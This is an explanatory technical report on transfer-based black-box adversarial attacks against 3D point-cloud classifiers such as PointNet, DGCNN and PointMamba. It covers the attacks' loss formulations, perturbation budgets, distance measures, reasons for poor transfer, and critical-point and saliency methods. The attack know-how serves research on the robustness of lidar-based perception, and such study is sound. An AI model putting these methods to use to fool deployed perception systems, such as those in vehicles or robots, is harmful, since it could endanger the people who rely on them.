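# Transfer-based black-box adversarial attacks on 3D point-cloud classifiers

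## What does it mean to attack a point-cloud classifier one cannot see inside?

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space, usually sampled from the surface of an object. Point clouds come from depth cameras and from lidar scanners, which measure distance with laser pulses. Self-driving cars and robots use neural networks to identify what the points belong to. The simplest of these networks is a classifier, which takes the coordinates of one object's points and outputs a label such as "chair" or "airplane".

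An adversarial attack alters an input slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. In a transfer-based black-box attack, the attacker works out the alteration on a model they hold, the surrogate, and submits the altered point cloud to a different model, the target. Because the attacker cannot see the target's parameters or test anything on it beforehand, the attack can work only if the two models share a weakness.

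Researchers studied such attacks on images first. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) was the first extensive study of attacks on networks that process 3D points directly. In *AdvPC*, Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019) describe their attack as the first designed to transfer from one point-cloud network to another.

### How a point cloud differs from an image

An image is a grid of pixels with fixed positions, so an attacker can change only their colours. A point cloud in its basic form has neither grid nor colour, only a list of n triples (x, y, z), with n usually 1,024 in this literature. Reordering the list does not change the object, so a classifier has to produce the same output for all n! orderings. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) presents a network built around this property and names two more that a good design needs: it should pick up the structure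 that neighbouring points form together, and its output should not change when the whole object is rotated or shifted.

Because a point cloud has no grid, an attacker can move points, add them anywhere in space, or delete them. Xiang and colleagues tried moving and adding points. Adding points has no counterpart in a fixed-size image, and the space of possible positions is so large that they started each new point on top of an existing one and let the optimisation push it away. They ruled out deletion so that the points would still cover the object. Other researchers delete the points that most influence the classifier's decision. Moving points has had the most attention, and the transfer attacks in this report use it. They keep the number of points the same, and each altered point corresponds to one known original point.

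### How the classifiers combine points

Nearly every experiment uses the same handful of classifiers. They differ mainly in how they combine information from separate points, so an attack built on one classifier has to also fool another that combines this information differently.

**PointNet** applies one small network, h, to every point separately, turning three coordinates into K numbers called features (1,024 of them in the standard design). For each feature it then keeps only the largest value found at any point, a step called max-pooling, and a last set of layers, γ, converts the K surviving numbers into class scores:

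f(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ( max over i of h(xᵢ) )

A maximum does not depend on order, which solves the shuffling problem. At most K points can supply a maximum. These are the critical points in the strict sense, and removing all the others would not change the output. When Qi and colleagues compared max-pooling with the alternatives on the same task, it reached 87.1% accuracy, against 83.8% for averaging and 45.0% for a network that received the points in sorted order. Deleting half the points lowered PointNet's accuracy by only 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose the points. PointNet's robustness to random damage did not protect it from attack, and Xiang and colleagues fooled it every time by shifting points.

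PointNet does not relate points to their neighbours before the final pooling. Qi, Yi and colleagues (2017) introduced **PointNet++** to fix this. It picks a spread of centre points, gathers the points within some radius of each centre, and runs a small PointNet on every group. It then repeats the procedure on the results, merging small patches into larger ones. The single-scale version (SSG) uses one radius per level, and the multi-scale version (MSG) uses several. Attack papers usually list the two as separate models, although they are closely related.

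**DGCNN** links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph. For each link, it computes a feature from the point's position and the offset to the neighbour, then takes the maximum over the point's links. The network, introduced in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), finds the neighbours again at each layer, by similarity of features instead of distance in space. Points on an aircraft's two wing tips can therefore become neighbours in the deeper layers.

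**PCT** uses attention, the mechanism behind large language models. Each point's new feature is a weighted sum over all the points, and the weight for a pair depends on how well their features match. In *PCT*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2020) got better results with offset-attention, which passes on the difference between the old feature and this sum. They also group neighbouring points before the attention layers, since attention alone tends to miss local detail.

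**PointMamba** is the newest of the five. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built it on a state-space model, a network that goes through a sequence one element at a time and updates an internal state. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while that of attention grows with the square of the length. A sequence needs an order, so PointMamba selects a spread of centre points and orders them along two Hilbert curves, paths that fill space while mostly keeping nearby points close together in the sequence. This reintroduces an order, but one that depends on the coordinates. Moving a centre point far enough therefore also changes its place in the sequence, a side effect that PointNet does not have.

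Newer attack papers add further targets. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six networks beyond the older ones, including PCT, the convolutional PointConv, and CurveNet, which gathers features along curves through the cloud. In *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used PointNet, DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba, a more varied set than the usual PointNet, two versions of PointNet++ and DGCNN.

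### The two datasets

Most of the evidence comes from ModelNet40, a collection of computer-aided design (CAD) models derived from the larger ModelNet. Wu, Song and colleagues (2014) built ModelNet in *3D ShapeNets* by gathering 151,128 models in 660 categories from online repositories, paying crowd workers to check the labels, and then removing irrelevant objects by hand. ModelNet40 now has 12,311 objects in 40 classes, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers sample 1,024 points evenly over each surface and scale the result to fit inside a sphere of radius 1, so the perturbation budget and all other distances are in units of that radius. They usually attack only 250 test objects, 25 from each of ten classes, a subset first used by Xiang and colleagues.

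Unlike CAD models, scanned objects are noisy and incomplete. *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (Uy, Pham and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ScanObjectNN dataset to show how much this matters. It contains 2,902 objects in 15 classes, taken from 3D scans of indoor scenes. The objects have holes where something blocked the scanner, and some versions include bits of floor or neighbouring furniture. The harder versions cut out each object five times, shifting, rotating or rescaling the box around it each time, which gives up to 14,510 clouds. Some attack papers presumably get their figure of 15,000 objects from this.

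Classifiers are less accurate on scanned objects than on CAD models. PointNet scores 89.2% on ModelNet40, a dataset of CAD models, but 79.2% on the cleanest version of ScanObjectNN, a dataset of scans, and 68.2% on the hardest. DGCNN scores 92.2%, 86.2% and 78.1% on the same three. Networks trained on CAD models and tested on scans do much worse, and none of the six that Uy and colleagues tried reached 50%, even with the background removed. An attack's results on ModelNet40 are therefore weak evidence about scanned objects, and attack papers that report both datasets deserve more weight.

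### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), a draft taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The three settings in the point-cloud literature differ in how much the attacker knows.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and can compute gradients, which give the direction to move each point to damage the classification most. In a query attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and estimates useful directions from the target's outputs on many trial clouds. Submitting so many clouds may attract attention. In a transfer attack, the attacker has neither the parameters nor the outputs. Pang and colleagues justify this setting by pointing to well-secured systems that leak no information about the model.

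That sounds like total ignorance, but the usual experiment grants the attacker a good deal:

- full access to the surrogate, including its gradients;
- the clean cloud and its correct label;
- the target's list of classes, since Tang and colleagues define the target as a classifier trained on the same label set as the surrogate;
- often the same training data too. Hamdi and colleagues trained all four of their classifiers on ModelNet40, along with the autoencoder that their attack relies on (a network that compresses a cloud and rebuilds it);
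- the ability to hand the target exact coordinates, with no scanner in between.

The attacker does not know the target's architecture or weights and cannot try again after seeing an output. These experiments therefore test whether an attack still works on a different architecture, but not whether it still works on a model trained on different data. Someone attacking a commercial system would probably face both differences at once. It is also harder to alter a real chair so that a scanner records the intended points than to edit a file of coordinates, and Xiang and colleagues left open how anyone would physically place the points their attack adds.

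### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write P for the clean cloud, y for its correct label, f_s for the surrogate and f_t for the target. The attacker looks for a list of displacements δ, one for each point. In its basic form the problem is:

maximise L( f_s(P + δ), y ) over δ, subject to D(P, P + δ) ≤ ε

L is the loss, which is high when the surrogate gives the correct label a low score. The attack increases this loss, which training reduces. D measures the distance between clouds, and ε is the perturbation budget. The transfer attack succeeds if f_t(P + δ) ≠ y.

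The target f_t appears only in the test for success, not in the problem the attacker solves, so the formula does not favour a δ that works on other models over one that exploits a quirk of the surrogate. Methods for improving transfer change the formula to favour a δ that transfers, often by adding a second term. Pang and colleagues write the general version as minimising −L + α·R, where R is meant to steer the search towards weaknesses that other networks share and α sets the weight of R.

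The attacker solves the problem in small steps, starting from tiny random displacements. At each step, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every coordinate, move the points slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and reduce any displacement that exceeds the limit. If the limit is 0.18 per coordinate, for example, they reduce a displacement of 0.21 to 0.18. Hamdi and colleagues and Pang and colleagues run 200 steps with a step size of 0.01, while Tang and colleagues run 2,000 steps.

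Some attacks set no fixed limit on the size of the alteration. Xiang and colleagues add the distance to the quantity they minimise, so the optimisation balances keeping the alteration small against making misclassification more certain. Two attacks may then make alterations of quite different sizes, so Hamdi and colleagues imposed the same hard limit on their own attack and on the older ones.

Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack must produce one wrong label chosen beforehand, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, of which ModelNet40 has 39 for each shape. Xiang and colleagues report only targeted attacks, on the grounds that untargeted ones are easier, but nearly all results in transfer research are untargeted. The untargeted attack that Hamdi and colleagues use aims at whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, and continues until that class's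 raw score exceeds every other by 30. With a wide margin on the surrogate, another model can score the shape somewhat differently and still misclassify it.

### Measuring how far a cloud has moved

Three distances come up again and again.

The **ℓ∞ distance** ("l-infinity") is the largest change in any single coordinate of any point. It compares each altered point with its own original. Most transfer papers use it for the hard limit, so ε = 0.18 means no coordinate may change by more than 0.18.

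The **Chamfer distance** compares the altered cloud with the original without matching each altered point to the point it came from. It uses the average distance from each point of the altered cloud to the nearest point of the original, and the same average from the original to the altered cloud.

The **Hausdorff distance** takes the largest of these nearest-point distances instead of the average. Attack papers commonly compute it only from the altered cloud to the original.

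Take a cloud of three points, A = (0, 0, 0), B = (1, 0, 0) and C = (0, 1, 0), and alter it in four ways.

| Alteration | ℓ∞ | Chamfer (same in each direction) | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise C by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Raise all three points by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Move C by 0.3 along all three axes | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Swap A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same ℓ∞ distance, though one alteration moves a single point and the other moves the whole object. In the last row, the ℓ∞ distance is large even though swapping two points leaves an unordered set unchanged.

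The Chamfer distance is an average, so it changes little when a single point strays. If one point in a realistic cloud of 1,024 moves by 0.3, the Chamfer distance rises by only about 0.0003, while the Hausdorff distance is 0.3. For this reason, *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2019) adds a Hausdorff term to its attack. Newer methods combine several measures. Pang and colleagues keep ℓ∞ as the limit and add a Chamfer penalty to the loss. Tang and colleagues penalise the Chamfer distance plus a tenth of the Hausdorff distance, then clip the perturbation to the ℓ∞ limit.

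Papers define the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances differently, so a reported distance is of little use without its formula. Xiang and colleagues square the distances and compute the Chamfer measure in only one direction, whereas *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) gives the Hausdorff distance without squaring. In the table's first row, squaring would change the Hausdorff distance from 0.3 to 0.09 and the Chamfer distance from 0.1 to 0.03.

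Most papers use budgets (ε) of 0.18 and 0.45, both from Hamdi and colleagues. They chose 0.18 because their attack on DGCNN reached its maximum success there, and 0.45 arbitrarily, as a midpoint of the remaining range up to 0.75. They did not base either number on a test of what people notice. Since the limit applies to each coordinate separately, a point can move by up to √3 times ε, which is about 0.31 for the smaller budget and 0.78 for the larger one, inside a sphere of radius 1. An attack that used the whole of the larger budget would wreck the shape, so staying within the budget does not guarantee that a change is hard to see.

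### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial clouds that a model misclassifies:

attack success rate = 100% × (adversarial clouds with a wrong label) ÷ (all clouds attacked)

The success rate is a white-box result when measured on the surrogate and a transfer rate when measured on a different target. Hamdi and colleagues divide by all the clouds they attacked, as in the formula, but some papers exclude clouds that the target misclassified before the attack. On the usual subset of 250 clouds, one cloud changes the rate by 0.4 percentage points.

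Hamdi and colleagues reran the point-shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues with a budget of 0.18, using PointNet as the surrogate. The attack fooled PointNet on all 250 clouds, but the same perturbed clouds fooled the multi-scale PointNet++ only 21 times (8.4%), about the same as that network's 8.5% error rate on unmodified clouds.

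## Why do ordinary attacks on point clouds rarely transfer?

Most attacks on point clouds fool the surrogate almost every time but rarely fool other models. The point-shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues, which later papers call 3D-Adv, does no better against DGCNN than against PointNet++. Pang and colleagues report that the clouds it generates on PointNet with a budget of 0.18 fool DGCNN 6.8% of the time. DGCNN mislabels about 8% of ModelNet40's unmodified test objects, so the 6.8% may include no successful attacks. Xiang and colleagues reported 1.9% for DGCNN, and Tang and colleagues report 1.4%. These lower figures presumably exclude clouds that DGCNN already got wrong.

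### How the early attacks search

3D-Adv adapts an image attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The attacker picks a wrong class t and minimises

max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(P′) − Zₜ(P′), 0 ) + λ·D(P, P′)

Here P′ is the altered cloud, Zᵢ is the surrogate's raw score for class i, D is the Euclidean length of all the displacements taken together, and λ sets the weight of the distance term. Suppose the attacker wants a bottle classified as "vase", and the surrogate scores it 8 for "bottle" and 5 for "vase". The first term is then 3. It shrinks as the gap between the scores narrows, reaches 0 when they are equal, and stays at 0 however much higher the "vase" score rises. After that, only the distance term is left, and it pulls the points back towards their original positions.

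Xiang and colleagues repeat this search in ten rounds, adjusting λ each time by binary search, and keep the smallest successful alteration. The average length of the whole displacement was 0.30. If spread evenly over 1,024 points, it would move each point by less than 0.01 in an object of radius 1.

Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020) introduced the KNN attack in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, aiming to make altered shapes that a 3D printer could produce. Stray points spoil a printed surface, so they replaced the distance term with the Chamfer distance from the altered cloud to the original and a penalty on any point unusually far from its k nearest neighbours, which gives the attack its name. Their misclassification term switches off only when the wrong class leads by 15, so the search goes some way past the surrogate's boundary. They tested the attack only on PointNet++,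 as a white-box attack. Seven of the ten objects they printed and rescanned still fooled the classifier.

GeoA3, the attack in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, has no such cut-off. Its misclassification term is −log of the surrogate's probability for the target class, so the push towards that class weakens as the probability approaches 1 but never stops. The attack also adds a penalty made up of the Chamfer distance, a tenth of the Hausdorff distance and a curvature term. To estimate the curvature at a point, it takes the unit vectors from the point to its 16 nearest neighbours and averages how closely they line up with the surface normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. The result is 0 on a flat patch and rises towards 1 on a spike. The curvature term penalises any difference in this value between an altered point and the nearest original one. Binary search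 again sets the weight of the whole penalty.

The table gives transfer rates from Pang and colleagues, who took the 3D-Adv and KNN figures from an earlier paper. The first three columns use PointNet as the surrogate. The averages cover all twelve pairings of PointNet, the two versions of PointNet++ and DGCNN.

| Attack | PointNet++ (MSG), ε = 0.18 | PointNet++ (SSG), ε = 0.18 | DGCNN, ε = 0.18 | Average, ε = 0.18 | Average, ε = 0.45 |
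|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 8.4% | 10.4% | 6.8% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| KNN | 9.6% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| GeoA3 | 20.0% | 19.6% | 7.2% | 12.4% | 12.5% |

GeoA3 transfers about twice as well as 3D-Adv from PointNet to PointNet++, but it does worse on enough other pairs that their averages are almost equal. If the KNN figures come from a run that kept the margin of 15, then a moderate margin on the surrogate does not make attacks transfer well either.

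### Stopping just past the boundary

A simple example shows why a short step across the surrogate's boundary often fails to fool other classifiers. Suppose two classifiers each have a flat boundary between the right label and a wrong one, and the clean cloud is at distance 1 from both boundaries. The shortest way across each boundary is along its normal, and the two normals differ by 60 degrees.

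An attack that penalises distance moves the cloud along the surrogate's normal and stops just past the surrogate's boundary, for example at 1.01. This moves the cloud only 1.01 × cos 60° = 0.505 along the target's normal, about half the distance to the target's boundary, so only the surrogate misclassifies it. To fool both models, a step of length s in the same direction must satisfy 0.5 × s > 1, so s must be greater than 2.

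A much shorter step would cross both boundaries if it went halfway between the two normals, at 30 degrees to each. A step of 1.16 is enough, because 1.16 × cos 30° ≈ 1.005. The attacker cannot compute this direction without the target's normal, but they can take a longer step or guess at directions that other models are likely to share.

The step needed to cross the target's boundary grows quickly as the angle widens. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. The step would then have to be about fifty times as long, and in half of all cases it would lead away from the target's boundary. Trained networks are more alike than this, and their boundaries curve, so this is closer to a worst case than a prediction.

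The last two columns of the table fit this account. Raising the budget from 0.18 to 0.45 hardly changes the averages, as one would expect of attacks that do not use their full budget. Tang and colleagues tested the effect of the distance penalty more directly on their own attack, CoSA, which alters a compressed encoding of the shape. As they increased the penalty's weight, transfer to DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba gradually fell, while success on the PointNet surrogate stayed about the same.

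The distance penalty only partly explains the poor transfer. Pang and colleagues ran a plain misclassification attack on PointNet with the hard limit of 0.18 but no distance penalty. It fooled the multi-scale PointNet++ 13.2% of the time and the single-scale version 14.9%. Adding a Chamfer penalty changed these rates to 11.6% and 15.8%, and DGCNN's rate stayed below 3% either way. Even without the penalty, the attack moved the points in directions that hardly affected the other networks.

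### Overfitting, grouping and outliers

Pang and colleagues attribute the poor direction to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation fits accidents of the surrogate, much as an overfitted model fits accidents of its training data. They picture the altered clouds that fool the surrogate as a region, only part of which also fools the target. A white-box search reaches this region easily, but nothing steers it toward the part that fools both models. Tang and colleagues similarly blame perturbations that depend too heavily on the surrogate's gradients.

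The best evidence for this predates both papers and comes from Xiang and colleagues, who tested their 3D-Adv clouds on a second PointNet trained from different starting weights. Only 5.5% of the clouds fooled it. The two networks had the same architecture, so differences in how networks group points cannot have caused the failure. The perturbations that failed must have depended on details of the first network.

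Grouping could still matter, since PointNet++ and DGCNN combine neighbouring points early on and PointNet does not. Tsai and colleagues suggest that learning at several scales may make PointNet++ less sensitive to small shifts, though they did not test this. The 3D-Adv transfer rates are too low to show whether grouping matters, at 5.5% on another PointNet, 3.9% on PointNet++ and 1.9% on DGCNN.

A cruder attack by Xiang and colleagues adds three compact clusters of points near the object instead of moving existing points. These clouds fooled the second PointNet 48.3% of the time and a PointNet trained on augmented data 46.5%, but DGCNN only 16.9% and PointNet++ 8.9%. So an attack strong enough to work on a PointNet with different weights still loses most of its success when the architecture changes. The comparison changes the entire network, so it does not isolate the effect of grouping.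 Added clusters may also behave differently from shifted points.

Fragile outliers may also limit transfer. Without a suitable constraint, an attack tends to move a few points a long way, and the surrogate's error can then depend on those points. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* reports a test of this on PointNet, the surrogate itself. A filter deleted the 1% of points that stood out most from their surroundings, about ten per cloud. The success rate fell from 100% to 1.42% for 3D-Adv, to 23.84% for KNN and to 83.47% for GeoA3. Most of GeoA3's advantage came from the Hausdorff term. Without it, the success rate was 24.51%. Making 3D-Adv push toward misclassification without stopping, as GeoA3 does, but with its old distance term, raised its rate only to 3.21%.

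Smoother attacks can also depend on exactly where the points lie. Tsai and colleagues rebuilt a surface from each attacked cloud and sampled new points from that surface. For cars, the untargeted attack on PointNet++ succeeded 95.3% of the time when they chose surface points close to the altered ones, and 18.1% when they chose points at random.

All these tests measure how fragile an attack is on the surrogate, which is a poor predictor of whether it transfers. GeoA3 survives the filter far better than 3D-Adv, but its average transfer rate is almost the same (12.4% versus 12.2%). Outliers explain why a simple filter stops the early attacks, but they explain little about why those attacks fail on other networks. Experiments more strongly support the explanation that the attacks depend on the surrogate's particular weights.

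### Transfer is not symmetric

Attacks often transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction, so overlap between the two models can't be all that matters. The first three rows below come from Pang and colleagues and the last two from Tang and colleagues, all on ModelNet40 with a budget of 0.18.

| Attack | Models A and B | Surrogate A, target B | Surrogate B, target A |
|---|---|---|---|
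| 3D-Adv | DGCNN and PointNet++ (SSG) | 31.2% | 6.0% |
| 3D-Adv | PointNet++ (MSG) and PointNet++ (SSG) | 28.4% | 9.6% |
| GeoA3 | DGCNN and PointNet++ (MSG) | 27.2% | 6.4% |
| KNN | PCT and PointMamba | 45.7% | 9.8% |
| KNN | PCT and DGCNN | 31.6% | 8.6% |

The two-classifier example can reproduce this with one change. If the angle stays at 60 degrees but the target's boundary moves from distance 1 to 0.4, a step of 1.01 along the surrogate's normal still covers 0.505 in the target's direction, which is now enough to fool it. An attack made on the weaker model stops at about 0.41 and covers only 0.205 in the other model's direction, where it needs to cover 1. Attacks should therefore transfer more easily from a model that is hard to fool to one that is easy to fool than the reverse.

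The 3D-Adv figures roughly fit this explanation if the single-scale PointNet++ is the easier model to fool. As a target, it fails on 10.4%, 28.4% and 31.2% of clouds, depending on the surrogate, while PointNet fails on 6.8% to 9.2%. Neither paper measured how far the clean clouds lie from each model's decision boundary, so the explanation remains a guess. Whether or not it is correct, the transfer rate from one model to another can't be used as the rate in the reverse direction, and an average depends on which models the researchers included. Even closely related models can differ, as the two versions of PointNet++ do.

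### Newer attacks that aim to be hard to see

If keeping changes small hinders transfer, attacks designed to go unnoticed should transfer poorly. Two recent attacks of this kind do not define "hard to see" simply as moving every point as little as possible.

HiT-ADV, from *Hide in Thicket* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2024), hides its changes in parts of the shape where people are unlikely to notice them. It picks regions that influence the classifier and conceal a deformation well, then bends each one with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped weighting that avoids stray points by making neighbouring points move together. *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in white-box tests, HiT-ADV fooled PointNet and DGCNN every time on ModelNet40 and disturbed the spread of curvature less than any of the ten other attacks compared. The paper's transfer comparison does not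 include HiT-ADV.

The Topo-ADV attack is designed to change a shape's topology, meaning its connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. To find these features in a set of points, it grows a ball around every point. As the balls merge, loops and hollows appear and later fill in, and the features that last longest usually belong to the object. Topo-ADV first optimizes the points to shorten the longest lifetimes, then to lengthen them, while a margin term encourages misclassification and several geometric terms limit changes to the surface's shape. It also removes any movement perpendicular to the surface, so the points slide along it.

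The search ends once the surrogate's misclassification is stable, and the margin term requires a lead of only 0.05, so by the reasoning above the attack should transfer poorly. Yet with a budget of 0.18, Nampoothiry and colleagues report transfer rates of 21.2% from DGCNN to PointNet and 22.9% from PointNet to DGCNN. On the same pairs, 3D-Adv reaches 9.2% and 6.8%, and PF-Attack, which was designed for transfer, reaches 21.3% and 24.8%.

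One possible reason is that Topo-ADV's changes are hard to see even though they are not small. A point that slides along a surface can move some distance and still end up close to another original point, which keeps the Chamfer distance low. At their default budget of 0.55, Nampoothiry and colleagues report a Chamfer distance of 0.0024 but a Euclidean displacement of 0.54, compared with a displacement of 0.22 for the attack by Pang and colleagues. It is unclear how much the topology contributes. Removing both the topological and the geometric terms lowered white-box success on PointNet only from 99.86% to 99.19%, and Nampoothiry and colleagues did not repeat that test for transfer.

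## What are critical points, and do different networks rely on the same ones?

Attacks that depend on one surrogate's details tend to fail on other models, so researchers have looked for weaknesses that networks share. One candidate is the points that matter most to the classification. If PointNet and DGCNN both recognise an airplane mainly by its nose, wings and tail, an attack on those parts might fool both. Pang and colleagues built their attack, CFG, on this idea.

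### The critical set in PointNet

Qi and colleagues use the term "critical set" for the points that supply the maxima in PointNet's pooling step. The example below uses a cloud of four points and a network with three features per point (K = 3). The numbers are features, not coordinates.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
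| c | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Points a, b and c each supply one maximum, so they form the critical set. Deleting d leaves the maxima at (0.9, 0.8, 0.7), so the later layers receive the same input. Deleting a lowers the first maximum to 0.5, which comes from d, so d becomes critical. An attacker who deletes points therefore has to recompute the critical set as they go.

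Qi and colleagues also explain that adding a point changes nothing if none of its features exceeds the cloud's current maximum for that feature. A point with features (0.6, 0.7, 0.7) could join the example cloud harmlessly, while one with (0.6, 0.85, 0.1) would raise the second value to 0.85. They call the set of all harmless positions the upper-bound shape. Any cloud that includes the critical set and stays within the upper-bound shape gets the same output as the original.

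In the PointNet paper's figures, the critical points trace the object's skeleton. The critical set can have at most K points, but this does not restrict the usual cloud, because K and the number of points in the cloud are both 1,024. The set can be much smaller, since one point may supply several maxima. The full PointNet also has two small alignment networks, each with its own max-pooling, so a point outside the main pooling's critical set can still affect the output by changing the alignment.

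Moving a point can change the output even when deleting it would not. If d moved far enough, one of its features could exceed the maximum. A tiny shift of d changes nothing, however, so its gradient is zero. Liu, Yu and Su (2019) note in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* that max-pooling hides some points from attacks that need gradients. Counts by Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025) in *Less Is More* are consistent with this. On ModelNet40, an iterated gradient attack moved 670 points per cloud on PointNet, but all 1,024 on DGCNN and two newer networks. An attack made on PointNet may therefore fail to move many points that another network uses.

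Qi and colleagues saw the critical set as a source of robustness. Losing half the points hardly affected PointNet but lowered the accuracy of VoxNet, a network that divides space into a grid of cells, from 86.3% to 46.0%. In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) saw the critical set as a weakness, because if the output depends on a small set, an attacker needs to remove only part of it. They extended the definition to grid-based networks by counting a cell as critical if removing it changes the pooled features. In one of their examples, PointNet labelled a person in a winter coat as a plant after losing 32 of 2,048 points. In the worst case, removing at most 6.5% of the occupied input reduced a network's accuracy to zero.

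### Scoring points in other networks

PointNet's definition of critical points is hard to apply to PointNet++ or DGCNN, which pool several times and combine neighbouring points. Even in PointNet, the definition does not rank the critical points. Researchers therefore began using saliency maps, which score every point.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, define a point's contribution as how much the loss rises when the point is deleted. Deletion has no gradient, so they approximate it by moving the point to the centre of the cloud, where it should carry almost no information about the shape. They checked the approximation on thousands of 1,024-point clouds by deleting 100 points from each cloud and moving the same 100 points to the centre in a copy. PointNet gave both versions the same label more than 95% of the time.

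The score then needs only the gradient that any white-box attack computes. Let c be the centre, found by taking the median of each coordinate, and let rᵢ be the distance of point i from it. The slope of the loss L as the point moves outward is

∂L/∂rᵢ = Σⱼ (∂L/∂xᵢⱼ) · (xᵢⱼ − cⱼ) / rᵢ

where j runs over the three axes. The saliency score is

sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ^(1+α)

Zheng and colleagues set α to 1, which makes the last factor rᵢ². If moving a point outward by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.002, the slope is −0.2. At distance 0.8 from the centre, that point scores 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, while a point at distance 0.4 with the same slope scores 0.032. The formula therefore gives more weight to points far from the centre, whatever the network.

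Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, wanted a score for small movements instead of deletions. Their sensitivity map considers only movements along the surface. It estimates the surface's direction at each point from the nearest neighbours and discards the part of the gradient perpendicular to it. If g₁ and g₂ are the remaining slopes along two perpendicular directions in the surface, the score is

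sᵢ = √(g₁² + g₂²)

Points can be ranked by the fastest rate at which sliding each one can change the gap between the network's raw score for the correct class and its highest raw score for any other class. When Huang and colleagues repeatedly perturbed the top 30% of points, accuracy fell by more than 40% on several networks.

The two maps can rank points quite differently. Huang and colleagues tried both in the same attack on PointNet++. The attack moves points one at a time and queries the network after each move. It succeeded on 95.8% of clouds with their own map, after an average of 417.0 queries, and on 92.6% with the saliency map of Zheng and colleagues, after an average of 987.9. A map of which points matter when deleted is therefore a worse guide to which points to move, as transfer attacks do.

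### Deleting or moving a few points

Zheng and colleagues tested their map by deleting 200 of 1,024 points. They removed the five highest-scoring points at a time and recalculated the scores after each round, because a point's importance depends on which others remain. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 after the deletions.

| Points deleted | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
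| Random | 87.7% | 88–90% | 89–91% |
| Those supplying the most maxima | 58.1% | – | – |
| Highest saliency | 44.3% | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Lowest saliency | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.3% |

The saliency map identifies more damaging points than the strict critical set does, even in PointNet, where the strict definition applies. Deleting the lowest-scoring points slightly improved accuracy, but in a comparison by Tang, Hao and colleagues, deleting the 200 lowest-scoring points fooled PointNet 57.8% of the time, almost as often as deleting the 200 highest-scoring points (60.5%). The two papers almost certainly used different procedures, so their figures for this method are not interchangeable.

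The deletions that Zheng and colleagues chose using PointNet also transferred to PointNet++ and DGCNN, whose accuracy on the remaining points dropped substantially. This is some of the most direct evidence that networks share important points, but it has another possible explanation. The deleted points form clusters, such as the base of a lamp, and people also mistake some of the remaining shapes for other objects. The networks may fail together simply because the remaining points no longer form a recognisable object.

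Attacks that move a few points avoid this problem, at least when the movements are small. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (Kim, Hua and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack designed to move as few points as possible. It fooled PointNet 89.4% of the time, moving an average of 36 points.

Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, reduced the number of points moved to one. They argue that earlier attacks chose the wrong points, because a point can pass through max-pooling but have little effect on the final output, and a plain gradient can be close to zero at an important point if the output has levelled off there. They instead rank points using integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from an uninformative input to the actual cloud. Moving only the top-ranked point fooled PointNet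 on 98.7% of the clouds it had classified correctly, PointNet++ on 99.1% and DGCNN on 90.9%.

These results are weaker evidence about small perturbations than the success rates suggest. On PointNet, the point ended up an average of about 0.85 from the original cloud, in an object whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. At least one coordinate must therefore change by about 0.49, more than both usual budgets (0.18 and 0.45). The average distance was 1.69 on DGCNN, and on PointNet++ it was 16.1, which is far outside the object. A filter for stray points would presumably remove such a point easily.

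### How much do the important points overlap?

Pang and colleagues claim that the key points of different networks overlap significantly. Their evidence is a set of pictures with the 200 highest-scoring points in red. The supplement shows these for six networks, from PointNet to PCT, on seven objects from ModelNet40 and four from ScanObjectNN. The red areas fall on similar parts of the objects, but the pictures include no count of shared points. Two sets of 200 points chosen at random from a cloud of 1,024 would share about 39 points, or 19.5%.

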